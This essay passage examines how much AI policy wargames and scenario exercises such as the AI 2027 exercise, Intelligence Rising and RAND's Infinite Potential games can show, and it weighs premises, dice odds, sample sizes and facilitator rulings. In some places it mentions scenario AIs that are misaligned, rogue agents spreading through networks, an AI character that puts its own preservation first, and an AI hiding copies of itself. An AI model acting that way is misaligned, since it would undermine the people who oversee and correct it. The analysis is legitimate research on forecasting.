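At least 100 people gave feedback on *AI 2027*, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work, and some of them may also have been players. Suppose that in late 2024 someone playing the president set up a committee to oversee the leading company, that a governance expert recommended such a committee in comments on a draft, and that one of the authors already had the idea. The published story contains an Oversight Committee, but readers could not tell from the text which of these led to it, or whether all three were necessary.

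The facilitator gives players a starting position taken from the authors' forecast, and the authors then use what happens in the session to judge the next version of the forecast. If players keep racing, the authors may become more confident that companies would race. That confidence comes partly from the players' judgement and partly from the authors' earlier decision to put China close behind. Separating the two would require sessions with different starting positions.

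The authors restarted repeatedly and explored many other branches, which makes the history even harder to reconstruct. A session may have persuaded them to abandon a branch that no reader ever saw. This could be the exercises' most valuable effect, and it would leave no trace in the published version.

The PDF and web editions of AI 2027 give different technical accounts of how Chinese spies copy Agent-2. Comparing them shows that the authors revised this passage, but not whether a reader, a security expert or further research prompted the change. To show that a session had changed an event, the authors would need to have kept the draft from before the session, a record of the surprising move, and a note of what they rewrote as a result.

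### Scenarios built from expert feedback

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, kept a clearer record. It developed *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios, between August 2024 and April 2025, when the AI Futures Project was also finishing its story. Experts read drafts, sent written comments and discussed the scenarios in online sessions, but CFG did not use role-play.

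The team listed 25 factors that could shape the future of AI, then cut the list to nine. These included whether AI can automate AI research, whether one developer has a clear lead, and whether countries sign a binding safety agreement. The team treated each factor as something that either happens or does not, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. It then discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest into about ten types, and wrote a year-by-year story for each.

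CFG recruited 20 experts from academia, civil society and government, and left out people with direct ties to industry. The experts received a first draft in September 2024 and joined structured feedback sessions that November. The team asked them whether the scenarios were plausible, what was missing and whether it had represented the main actors well. It also asked specialists about their own fields, so a biosecurity expert might comment on AI and biological weapons. Afterwards the team grouped similar comments, checked them for consistency and drew up a list of changes.

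CFG's account of one of those changes gives the original assumption, the objection and the revision, which is the kind of detail missing from the record of *AI 2027*. In its first draft of the Arms Race scenario, CFG assumed that competition between state-backed AI projects would lead to acute conflict. Feedback suggested that countries might instead act more cautiously and settle into a long, polarised standoff. CFG thought both outcomes mattered for policy, so it gave the scenario two endings.

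CFG's advantage is its record-keeping, and the AI Futures Project could have kept similar records of its sessions. Expert feedback is not a better test of how governments would behave. An expert can predict that countries would be cautious without having to stay cautious while a rival pulls ahead, as a player would, and no opposing player responds to the expert's comments on a draft.

The two projects are also not independent. Kokotajlo and Lifland were both among CFG's experts, and CFG used the computing forecast from *AI 2027* to set upper limits for its own estimates. If the two sets of authors agree about something, they may have got it from the same people.

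When CFG's experts disagreed about whether an arms race would end in war, CFG could write both versions, one of which includes an invasion of Taiwan. Kokotajlo and his co-authors were writing a single storyline up to the committee's vote, so if their sessions split in the same way, they had to choose one result.

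## The view that sessions explore possibilities and train people but do not forecast

Other people who run AI exercises do not turn their sessions into a single story, so they never have to choose one result. Two groups have published what they learned from running such exercises. In Intelligence Rising, designed by researchers in Britain and the United States, players race towards powerful AI over many imagined years. In RAND's Infinite Potential series, officials and analysts respond to a crisis that RAND's staff wrote in advance.

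Both groups want people to practise decisions they may one day have to make. Girven, who writes about the series for RAND, says its goal is "not prediction but preparedness". Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, describe Intelligence Rising as mainly a teaching exercise. They think the future of AI is so uncertain that policymakers should look for proposals that work across a wide range of events.

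### The rules of Intelligence Rising

Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried an AI strategy role-play in July 2017, and Intelligence Rising grew out of it the following year. In the early free-form games, the designers tested teams that had no advanced AI research of their own and no authority over those that did. These teams had few useful moves and rarely affected the result. The structured game has two government teams and two technology company teams, typically the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent.

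A five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019 produced the first full set of rules. Each turn covers about two years. The teams negotiate, then commit to their moves without seeing each other's, and the facilitator resolves all the moves at once. Each team gets two policy actions per turn, which can be anything the players think of, so a government that uses both on Taiwan has none left for regulating AI. Each team also divides its research effort among projects on a technology tree, a chart showing which advances depend on which others. Players can keep either kind of move secret. The facilitator settles contested actions using dice and each team's scores for soft power, military power, cyber power and money.

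An online version followed in 2020. Its technology tree has two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The fourth and highest level is what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll determines whether it is safe. The online version also added win conditions for each team and conditions under which everyone loses, whereas players of the AI 2027 exercise do not play to win.

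Win conditions can change how people behave. In one online game, the United States and China spent six imagined years negotiating an agreement to stop most research on AI capabilities. When China's growing cyber power threatened to win it the game, the American players agreed to look the other way while Alphabet researched cyber weapons. Alphabet's player went further and openly began work on human-level AI. China attacked the company's headquarters, and the United States retaliated with nuclear weapons. One of the American players later regretted breaking the agreement, and pointed out that under the rules either one team won or everyone lost.

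### How the facilitators drew lessons from 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The games took almost 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each.

The lessons come mostly from the facilitators' memories. Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game, summarizing events and ranking eleven themes by prominence, but the team has forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Facilitators had also written reports for the client for about a quarter of the games. Alexander Saeri, the one author who had not run any games, gave each facilitator copies of their own forms as a reminder. Working alone, each facilitator then listed what policymakers need to know, which storylines kept recurring, and how their own views had changed. Saeri then led a meeting in which the three facilitators put their answers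 on virtual sticky notes and sorted them into groups. The recurring storylines fell into twelve groups.

Listing answers separately was sensible because it stopped the first speaker from setting the agenda. But the facilitators had been swapping lessons for years, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among three strangers would. Most of the findings are also worded as "often" or "in most games". The forms could have supported counts for 17 games, which would have been more useful to anyone judging how likely an event is.

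### Recurring storylines

Theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events across all the games. Late in a game, one alliance often led in cyber power while the other led in AI research, so a single successful theft could cancel out a lead built over the whole game. In Intelligence Rising, players decide for themselves whether to steal, and they usually do. This gives some support to the Chinese theft in *AI 2027*, which sessions starting in April 2027 could not test, though the game encourages players to use cyber power by giving it a score.

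Races between the teams also tended to end in conflict. In quite a few games, the side that was behind launched a cyber or military attack to stop the leader from finishing. A few games included nuclear strikes. In around a third of the most recent games, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, China invaded Taiwan to take control of its chip factories, which slowed AI development but did not stop it. The AI Futures Project is less specific, saying only that China invades in some of its sessions.

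More than one team often reached the highest level of AI on the final turn. Each of those teams then rolls separately for safety, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. If each system had a 70% chance of being safe, two systems would both be safe 49% of the time, and three would all be safe 34% of the time. A close finish is therefore dangerous even when every developer is fairly careful. *AI 2027* is mostly about one leading company, and a writer who had watched many of these games might have given the runners-up a larger role.

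Good outcomes almost always needed coordination between governments or companies, and pausing before the highest level of AI often helped. But players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games. When they did, the facilitator could ask each party in private whether it would comply or cheat, and usually at least one cheated.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that no team in the 43 games chose to delay deploying its most advanced AI over safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many of these players knew about AI risk and had argued for safety in character. In the online game with the broken agreement, China's player spent years on safety checks before full deployment, but only after gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else. The result fits the race ending of *AI 2027* better than the slowdown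 ending.

Another result casts doubt more directly on the slowdown ending, in which the president uses the Defense Production Act against OpenBrain's rivals. In Intelligence Rising, the US government often forms partnerships with AI companies late in the game but very rarely invokes the Act. According to the facilitators, the companies have too much money and influence by then. A real president might act sooner or more forcefully than the players do, but this result would still give an author good reason to reconsider having the president use the Act.

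### Limits and changed minds

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge limits to their study. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote up the results, and they say this pushed the stories in particular directions. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and their rulings varied, for instance on whether a government could nationalise a company.

The players were mostly young, well-educated and affluent people from Europe and North America. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in, or were training for, AI development or governance. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI. The other 38 were for existing groups, including AI companies, think tanks, university courses and student societies. The list of client types has no category for governments, though three games are listed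 under "other". Many players were more comfortable playing Western actors than Chinese ones, and even American players struggled to switch from a Democratic president to a Republican one.

The game also limits its companies to giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft. Start-ups appear only as outside shocks, although they led much of the real progress during the years of the study.

The designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality. They wanted players to leave thinking that progress might be faster than the players had assumed, and a short timescale kept the game's geopolitics familiar. By 2024, the game's pace had proved closer to reality than the designers' own earlier estimates. They do not claim this as a successful forecast, and they are right not to, because they chose the pace for its effect on players.

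The facilitators think that many players left more willing to take transformative AI seriously and, after seeing other teams wreck their plans, more humble about strategy. These are impressions from conversations during and just after games. The team has begun a separate study with surveys and interviews to measure the effects properly.

The facilitators changed their own minds too. After years of running games, they say they are much more worried that an AI race could lead to direct military conflict, and more accepting of the idea that China might win such a race, provided that Western countries kept their autonomy. These changes fit poorly with the view that sessions only explore and train. Someone who becomes more worried about a war has usually raised their estimate of how likely or how bad it would be, even if they never publish a date or a probability. *AI 2027* describes much the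 same influence from its own exercises.

### RAND's ready-made crises

Infinite Potential sessions are shorter and more controlled. Each lasts two hours, involves 10 to 16 people and requires no preparation. In the robot insurgency exercise, players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, which brings together the heads of the main departments to advise the president. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Players represented the interests of their departments but did not have to imitate real officials.

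An expert briefs the group on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the group discusses what to recommend. A second briefing then describes how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse. RAND staff write both briefings beforehand, so the second does not depend on what the group recommended after the first. A notetaker records the discussion. Analysts then look for the questions the group's advice depended on, the capabilities it wished the government had, and the plans it wished someone had already written.

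Smith and colleagues give the fullest account of the method. In their scenario, hackers take over vehicles, drones and other machines across the United States, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the committee learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer networks worldwide.

In all four runs, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. The government could not easily do both, so players asked for a much faster way to find out who had launched an attack. They also listed steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting military communications and isolating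 suspect data centres.

Current or former US officials took 17 of the 50 places across the four runs. The fourth group consisted entirely of officials, while the third had one official and eleven analysts. All four groups faced the same crisis, apart from small adjustments between runs, so it is possible to ask whether officials gave different advice from analysts, but Smith and colleagues do not report a comparison.

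*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a tabletop exercise about competition with China. Players first hear that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI is roughly AI that matches people at every intellectual task. Then a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for support.

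Players disagreed about what to do because they held different beliefs about AI. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response and were willing to bypass the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China. How much time players thought they had also depended on how they defined AGI.

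RAND has since applied the method to other subjects. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises, with 119 participants, about the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped to create. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the first turn, criminals misuse an AI model whose developer the government has backed, which gives the officials some leverage. They lose that leverage in the second turn, when an equally capable model appears that anyone can download.

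The largest published set of games deals with economic disruption. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., 2026) brings together 26 games from April 2025 to May 2026, with players from government, business and civil society. Sytsma and three co-authors conclude that AGI could disrupt the economy and society faster than the government could respond with any of its current tools. In nearly every game, players warned that job losses could overwhelm existing safety nets. Because these players had just worked through a scenario about severe economic disruption, their warnings are better evidence of the weakness of the safety nets than of the chance that AGI will cause mass unemployment.

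### What RAND says its games can show

Smith and colleagues consider games useful when nobody yet knows which factors matter in a problem or how they affect one another. They also think much US policy on AGI will be made in response to particular crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with everything in advance. If so, it helps to discover before a crisis that nobody has a plan for shutting down infected machines.

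They make modest claims for the results. Their list of useful capabilities covers only what players raised, and they would want many more runs of a scenario before judging which policies are best. They also plan to repeat the exercise with changed conditions, such as letting players identify the attacker quickly, to see how much that would help.

RAND says the games are not predictions. The robot insurgency cannot show how likely an AI is to rebel, because RAND's staff wrote the rebellion into every run. The same is true of China's $200 billion programme. RAND had held 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player-hours, by around the time its first report appeared in October 2025, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. More runs reveal more about how people respond to the chosen crises, but they don't help predict which crisis will happen.

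### Fixed stories and open stories

RAND gives participants a fixed story and observes their decisions, whereas in the AI 2027 exercise participants' decisions determine what happens. Intelligence Rising is closer to the AI 2027 exercise but has more written rules.

| | Infinite Potential | Intelligence Rising | AI 2027 exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of later events | A briefing written in advance | Players' moves, scores and dice | Players' moves, the facilitator's judgment and dice |
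| Opponents | None in the room | Three other teams | Other players |
| Players' task | Advise the president | Meet their team's win conditions | Act as their character would |
| Main purpose | Find gaps in preparation | Teach and explore | Judge which plot steps are believable |

With an open story, players have to deal with the consequences of their decisions. Suppose a group in the robot insurgency exercise blames China, recommends sending ships towards Taiwan, and learns a week later that a rogue AI was responsible. RAND's facilitator asks the group to look back on its earlier advice, but nobody plays the Chinese government, which now has American ships off its coast. In an open session, someone would play that government, and the American players would have to ask that person for help. Narrative forecasts consist largely of such chains of action and response, so a scenario author has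 good reason to prefer the open design.

The drawback is that sessions quickly stop being comparable. If players face three realistic options in each of three turns, there are 27 possible paths, more than the roughly 25 sessions that informed *AI 2027*. By the middle of the story, hardly any two groups will face the same question. An author who wants to know whether a committee would keep using Agent-4 may find that only a few sessions produced a similar committee with similar evidence and a similar Chinese threat.

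RAND's format would suit that question better. An author could give twenty groups the same memo about Agent-4, tell them that China is two months behind, and count the votes, then repeat the exercise with twenty other groups who are told that China is six months behind. Each run would take two hours instead of four, and the difference between the two sets of votes would show how much the length of America's lead matters to people in that position. The AI Futures Project has not reported running anything like this, although its story branches at that vote.

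A scenario author could still object that exploration is not enough. Governments have limited money and attention, so they must choose which crises to prepare for, partly by how likely each one is. RAND makes such a choice whenever it writes a scenario. Smith and colleagues picked the loss of control over AI because people often discuss it as a national security risk and because the harm could be very large. A forecaster would want to estimate its probability as well, and would argue that leaving the estimate out only hides the judgment of likelihood behind the choice.

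RAND has a good answer for decisions made once a crisis has begun. A government that can quickly tell a Chinese attack from a rogue AI does not need to have predicted which would happen, and some precautions are worthwhile in either case. The answer is weaker for decisions made before a crisis, such as whether to speed up American AI development or seek an agreement with China. In the Two Moonshots games, that choice depended on whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage and on how dangerous the technology would be, so someone has to estimate both before the government can act sensibly.

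Role-play may still be a poor source for the forecast that a narrative needs. The Two Moonshots players relied on their own beliefs about AGI and still disagreed after six sessions. An author who ran the same sessions would learn what people with each belief tend to recommend, but would need other evidence to decide which belief to build into the story.

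## The view that sessions return their designers' assumptions

Some sceptics doubt that sessions provide any evidence about the most important parts of a forecast. The designer decides who is ahead, how fast AI improves and what the AI character is likely to want. Players then spend four hours working out what follows, and the designer may take the result as confirmation of those assumptions. Defenders answer that every exercise needs starting assumptions and that the players still make their own choices. Both sides have a point, because the assumptions completely determine some results but barely affect others.

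### Premises that players cannot test

The race between America and China is the clearest case of circularity. The AI Futures Project's exercise opens in April 2027 with a model already stolen and the race already close, and AI then improves at the pace the forecast predicts. If the players race, that is not evidence for any of these premises, because the players were given them in their briefing.

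Such premises can explain much of what happened in a game at The Curve in November 2024. The podcast host Nathan Labenz, who played at a different table from Mowshowitz, described the game in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (2024). Labenz played the AI safety teams, the press and the public. He decided that no test could reassure him on such a short timetable, so he demanded limits on how fast OpenAI's systems could improve. The player for OpenAI refused, because China would win. Labenz then blew the whistle, and Congress formed a committee that did little. Later, China saw that it was about to run out of options and went to war with the United States over Taiwan.

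The briefing gave the OpenAI player a good reason to refuse. In it, China had the same kind of AI as OpenAI, only slightly weaker at every stage of the game, so a company that slowed down could expect to lose its lead. If the briefing had put China three years behind, the player would have needed a different reason. The refusal is therefore some evidence of how a company might behave in a close race, but not that the race will be close, since the briefing assumed that.

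These premises were in the exercise more than four months before *AI 2027* was published. Players disagree about when the scenario was set. Mowshowitz, in *AI 92 Behind the Curve* (2024), puts the takeoff in 2026, while Labenz says the game was set in 2027. By Labenz's account, the AI started out weaker than in the published version, about as useful as an ordinary office worker, and became far more capable than people within a year. China was just behind, possibly because it had stolen the technology. OpenAI had not released its best system, so the public did not know what was happening.

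The version at The Curve already had the fast takeoff, the close rival and the secrecy of the published story, so its authors could not have learned any of these from watching people play it. The game started with weaker AI, though, so a government could have stepped in early. Congress's feeble response slightly supports the authors' belief that governments will not do so, but one person was playing the whole of Congress.

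The authors reply that April 2027 is the last point in their story that feels to them anything like a robust prediction. That is a reasonable way to choose a starting position, but it makes every result conditional on the story's premises. Suppose an author thinks the premises are 40% likely, and players race in 90% of sessions. The probability that the premises hold and a race follows is then 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. A reader who accepts the same results but thinks the premises are only 10% likely gets 9%. Both may also expect a race under other premises, which these sessions did not explore.

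The starting position also limits what players have time to do. In the published story, superintelligence arrives about eight months after April 2027. Players in the AI 2027 exercise can order a cyberattack, merge two companies or delay a model in that time, so those are the moves to expect. They can't build chip factories or wait for an election, and a slow change in public opinion would come too late. They also don't have the six imagined years that the American and Chinese teams in one Intelligence Rising game spent negotiating an agreement to stop most AI research. They could still reach an agreement, since players in one variant with an unusually worried US government did manage a pause.

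Robert Wright, the writer who interviewed Labenz, asked how much of this depends on AI crossing a threshold and then taking off. Labenz thought that most people in the field take a fast takeoff seriously, but doubted that a large majority expect one. He agreed that events would look very different without one. The exercise cannot help settle whether to expect a fast takeoff, because AI takes off on schedule in every session.

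### Odds that the designers choose

The alignment roll can have a larger effect on the endings than anything the players do. For illustration, suppose that a session ends well 90% of the time when the AI has the goals its makers intended (an aligned roll), and 10% of the time when it does not. If one face of a six-sided die means an aligned AI, the share of good endings is:

(1/6 × 0.9) + (5/6 × 0.1) = 23%

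Now suppose that the designers replace the die with a coin toss:

(1/2 × 0.9) + (1/2 × 0.1) = 50%

Good endings have more than doubled, even though no player has made a different choice. Someone told only that half of all sessions end well might conclude that people handle the crisis fairly competently, but most of the improvement came from the coin.

Both games at The Curve ended with a benign AI. In Labenz's game, the American president handed control of the military to the AI to win the war over Taiwan. The AI won, and China accepted a face-saving peace instead of using nuclear weapons. The players found out what the AI wanted only after that. The AI Futures Project's summary of the exercise does not give the odds of an aligned AI, so readers cannot tell how likely this result was. Both games would get an aligned AI once in 36 tries if the chance at each table was one in six, and once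 in four if it was one in two.

Labenz says that everyone lived roughly happily ever after, though the players had sunk ships and put chip factories out of action. Someone else might not have called this a good ending. The roll can also produce an AI that is between aligned and hostile. Steven Adler, who wrote *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, drew an AI character that wasn't evil but would put its own preservation ahead of what was right for humanity.

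The designers could remove most of this problem by reporting the endings separately for each kind of roll. In the example, the 90% and the 10% don't depend on the odds of the roll, and players can affect both. If players became more careful and raised the share of good endings after a misaligned roll from 10% to 30%, the overall share with the six-sided die would rise from 23% to 40%. But raising the odds of an aligned roll from one in six to three in eight would also produce 40%. Only separate figures would show which change had caused the rise.

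Dice also decide events during play, and the players may set the odds. In Labenz's game, players estimated how likely each outcome was, and a roll based on their average estimate decided the result. When America and China fought over Taiwan, estimates of America's chance of winning ranged from one third to two thirds, with an average of around half. Labenz was struck that the players did not expect America to dominate. Their estimates are a useful record of what a well-informed group believed in 2024, but the roll adds nothing to them. Over many rolls, America would win about half the time, which the organisers could have learned by polling the players.

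Mowshowitz noticed how much depended on when AIs become superhumanly persuasive. One reader of *AI 92 Behind the Curve* liked the idea of rolling dice for such questions too, to choose among the options the designers find plausible. This would improve on a single fixed assumption, as long as the facilitator recorded which option applied in each session.

### How much 25 sessions can rule out

When a reader asked why Agent-4 did not protect itself, one of the story's writers answered that players had never tried the moves the reader had in mind. It is unclear how much can be inferred from a move's absence in about 25 sessions.

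Suppose players make the move in a fraction *q* of sessions. If the sessions are independent, the chance that it never appears in *n* of them is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With 25 sessions, this chance is 5% when *q* is 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or about 11%. So after 25 sessions without the move, a forecaster can be fairly confident that such players make it in less than about 11% of sessions. They might still make it in one session out of ten, and a story about the end of human control may depend on a move that rare.

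However, the sessions are not independent. Many players have read the same story, and they all start from much the same position under the same few facilitators. If this makes the 25 sessions equivalent to only five independent ones, the upper bound rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%, and the absence of the move shows very little.

Even a small correlation between sessions can cause this loss of information. By a standard formula from survey statistics, *n* observations with a correlation of *ρ* between any two of them carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. If *ρ* is one sixth, 25 sessions are equivalent to five independent ones, 100 are equivalent to 5.7, and no number is equivalent to more than six. Repeating the same exercise therefore soon adds little, while changing the rules, the facilitator or the starting position lowers the correlation and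 makes each new session more informative.

The count should also include only sessions in which the move made sense. An AI with the goals its makers intended has no reason to hide copies of itself from them. If the AI's goals conflicted with its makers' in only 12 of the 25 sessions, the bound would be 22%, even if the sessions were fully independent.

The same caution applies to events that occur in every session. The AI Futures Project reports cyberattacks in all of its more than 30 runs. If the runs were independent, this would mean that such players produce cyberattacks at least 90% of the time. But every run begins just after a major theft of AI technology, so anyone who doubts the theft can discount the whole series.

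These bounds all describe what the players do. A general might immediately think of a move that never occurs to a group of AI policy researchers, and more sessions with similar researchers would not reveal it.

### Rulings made in minutes

The player who wished that the game master had more time to consider creative strategies identified a problem that also affects the counts. The facilitator can use earlier sessions to judge a familiar move, such as a cyberattack, but has only a couple of minutes to judge a new one and must rely on their own picture of how the world works. In Adler's session, the facilitator came from the *AI 2027* team.

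A player might propose an unusual way for America and China to check that neither is training a new model. A facilitator who expects such schemes to fail might give it a 15% chance of working, and the roll would probably go against it. The notes would then show another failed attempt at a pause, which could strengthen the facilitator's belief that pauses fail. Even though everyone acted in good faith, the notes would present the facilitator's opinion as a result the players had produced.

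Rulings matter even more when a game has few rules. In *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer describes a Berkeley test of The Endgame, a separate exercise by D. Scott Phoenix with about 40 players. The game had no limits on resources, so a company could simply announce a new model and China could declare a cyberattack. Players could not tell whether building a chip factory in Texas would use up their whole turn. After two rounds of grumbling, the three people playing the public tried to overthrow the US government. The game ended before anyone decided whether they had succeeded.

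The designer wanted to limit each team's actions by its supplies of money, talent, computing power, infrastructure and chip-making capacity, which would leave the facilitator fewer rulings to make. Someone would still have to decide how much of each resource a coup or a chip factory requires. Those requirements would still reflect the designers' beliefs, but critics could read the list and argue about it before the game.

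Averaging the players' guesses, as at Labenz's table, is another way to reduce the influence of one person's judgment. It works best when the players know different things. If everyone in the room has the same view of China, the average will be no better than the facilitator's guess.

The designers could test how serious the problem is by describing fifty contested moves from past sessions to several facilitators separately and asking each for the odds of success. If the answers were close, critics could worry less about rushed rulings. If one facilitator gave a Chinese peace offer a 10% chance and another gave it 50%, the result of a session would depend heavily on who was running it.

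### A wargame about animals that ended in superpower conflict

Another group's experience partly tests the sceptics' case. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a session held in Warsaw in September 2025 with 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement. Sentient Futures, which promotes the welfare of all sentient beings, wanted to see whether the movement's strategies would still work if AI progressed rapidly. It had first run the AI 2027 exercise unchanged to learn the mechanics. It then wrote a new scenario about animals, ran it once at another event, and revised it for Warsaw.

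The Warsaw game lasted three hours and began in an imagined January 2029. China was introducing an AI-run system for farming caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa. Players in pairs represented governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, campaigners, funders and the media. After the second of four rounds, the players heard that American companies had built AGI.

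The animals soon became a side issue. The US government banned cultivated meat (meat grown from cells) in the first round, tightened controls on chip exports and refused the Chinese chicken system. Campaigners in Africa could not compete with cheap protein. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike against the use of its technology in animal farming. They had some success until AGI made them replaceable and the government ordered the company to fire them. A pause in AI development collapsed. By the last round, China was stockpiling food and the major powers were preparing for what looked like a third world war. The earlier run of the animal scenario had also ended in escalation between the US and China.

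There is a good argument that the players were responding to a real pull towards superpower conflict, which the designers' wishes cannot fully explain. The players came to talk about chickens, had different priorities from the usual AI crowd, and started with a different crisis, almost two years later than in *AI 2027*. The organisers did not want the game to go this way, and said that next time they would make players focus more of their actions on animals than on the AI race.

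But the game had more in common with the AI 2027 exercise than its different subject suggests. Sentient Futures adapted it from that exercise, thanks the AI Futures Project for early guidance, and names Lifland among the people who helped. The game was meant to test animal advocacy under both fast AI progress and geopolitical stress, so some tension between great powers was part of the design. The briefing put a Chinese AI system at the centre of the plot. Because both runs used versions of the same scenario, the second adds little to the first.

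The choice of roles may also encourage conflict. The designer who wrote about The Endgame observed that a game with only two state actors "perhaps presupposes conflict between them". The Endgame once included the European Union, but the EU's players found little to do. In the version with only America and China, the two went to war early. That explanation fits the Warsaw game less well, because the EU had real influence there. It blocked the Chinese chickens until China offered a cage-free version, and later agreed to supply China with parts for making chips.

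Intelligence Rising is a better comparison because other people designed it. Its turns are also longer, so a lack of time is a weaker explanation for the races and conflicts in its games. But its designers also cast America and China as the leading governments and sped up AI development.

These games make it likely that the pull toward racing or fighting is real for people who accept the premises. Players with different interests, under several sets of rules, keep concluding that a country will race or fight if it expects its rival to gain a lasting advantage. None of the games can show how likely real governments are to be in that position.

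To learn more, designers would have to vary the premises. They could put China three years behind in some sessions, add a third country with its own powerful AI in others, and let AI improve slowly in the rest. If players still raced, *AI 2027* could reasonably claim that the race does not depend on their starting position. If the race disappeared whenever China was far behind, the assumption about China's position would need the most evidence.

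*Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI* says people find this kind of variation tiring and proposes having AI run games in a chat app. Language models could play 5 to 100 times as many games, with different starting situations, speeds of AI progress and chances of alignment. The paper concedes that AI players would bring their own assumptions, but considers people's assumptions more rigid. That may be optimistic, because models learn from a great deal of writing about AI. If this includes *AI 2027*, a thousand automated games could all repeat its plot.

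### Objections to the story

Many critics of *AI 2027* object to its plot, and their objections may not apply to the sessions. One critic thought in August 2025 that nearly every important detail was wrong and that the story read like a pitch to OpenAI's investors. In this critic's view, OpenBrain is a thinly disguised OpenAI, its American competitors are almost absent, and the only named rival is DeepCent. Chinese AI is also misaligned in both endings and only American AI ever turns out well, so in the story making AI safe amounts to making America win.

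A reader replied that the American rivals are in the story but matter less because their models are weaker. The story does place them three to nine months behind OpenBrain. Still, the critic was right that they have little to do, and the AI Futures Project later wrote a scenario with two American companies only a month behind OpenBrain.

The objection applies to some sessions more than to others. At Labenz's table, one player represented OpenAI and another represented Anthropic, Meta and Google, so OpenAI had rivals, but those three had little chance to compete with each other because one person played them all. The Montréal version has no rival American company among its six listed roles, so the objection applies to that session too unless the facilitator adds one.

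The critic also complained that the story needs so many of the authors' expectations to come true that a single surprise would make the later events wildly unlikely. This is a fair warning about any long story, but a weaker complaint about sessions, where play continues on a different path after a surprise.

The AI Futures Project offers critics $100 for finding an error in the story, at least $250 for changing its mind about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. A critic who suspects that the exercise is biased has a harder task, because they would first need to see the full rules.

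The same critic worried that readers would take *AI 2027* mainly as a warning about China. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The critic took this answer as a sign that the story had failed. A defender replied that American officials had seen new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade. The defender was encouraged that Vance had not dismissed a pause.

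Vance was not playing a game when he gave the same reason for hesitating as the OpenAI player at The Curve. This is modest evidence that the reason matters outside the exercises, though it would be stronger if he had not read the story.

### Rehearsals treated as evidence

Another complaint concerns how the public interprets exercises. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) responds to an Axios report that AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of a major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, which they expected within 6 to 12 months. Lawson argues that journalists treat such a scenario as evidence of the threat it depicts, and that readers assume the disaster must be likely because serious people are rehearsing for it.

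Lawson traces the habit to the Cold War and to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that it had helped change his views. RAND later borrowed the name for a planning method, which it still uses for its AGI games. In a RAND exercise published in 1996, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson points out that in the present war with Iran, cyberattacks have so far been the least effective part of Iran's response.

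Lawson suspects that AI companies use these exercises to tell Congress a story that suits them, though he accepts that planning for disasters is worthwhile and that political scientists have been making wargames more systematic. He does not discuss *AI 2027*, but his warning also applies to anyone who treats the roughly 25 exercises that informed it as 25 tests of its plot. Readers can judge the effort involved from that number, but not which events the exercises tested or how often players departed from the plot.

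Organisers can make a similar mistake about their own games. In the Warsaw session, a frustrated donor tried to assassinate the American president. The next day the political activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated, and Sentient Futures wrote that real events had echoed parts of the game that seemed outrageous. But players invent dozens of events in three hours, and a few will resemble the news by chance. To treat the match as support for the game, the organisers would also have to count the events that had no counterpart, such as an executive order banning cultivated meat and the mass firing of vegan engineers.

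## Do role-players choose as real leaders would?

Even a session with the right premises will mislead if its players don't behave like the people they represent. An author who judges a plot step by what players do needs the person playing the president to choose roughly as a real president would. RAND needs this much less, because if players notice that nobody has written a plan, the plan is missing no matter who they are. Sceptics doubt that a short briefing can give anyone a president's incentives.

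### How a player's position differs from a leader's

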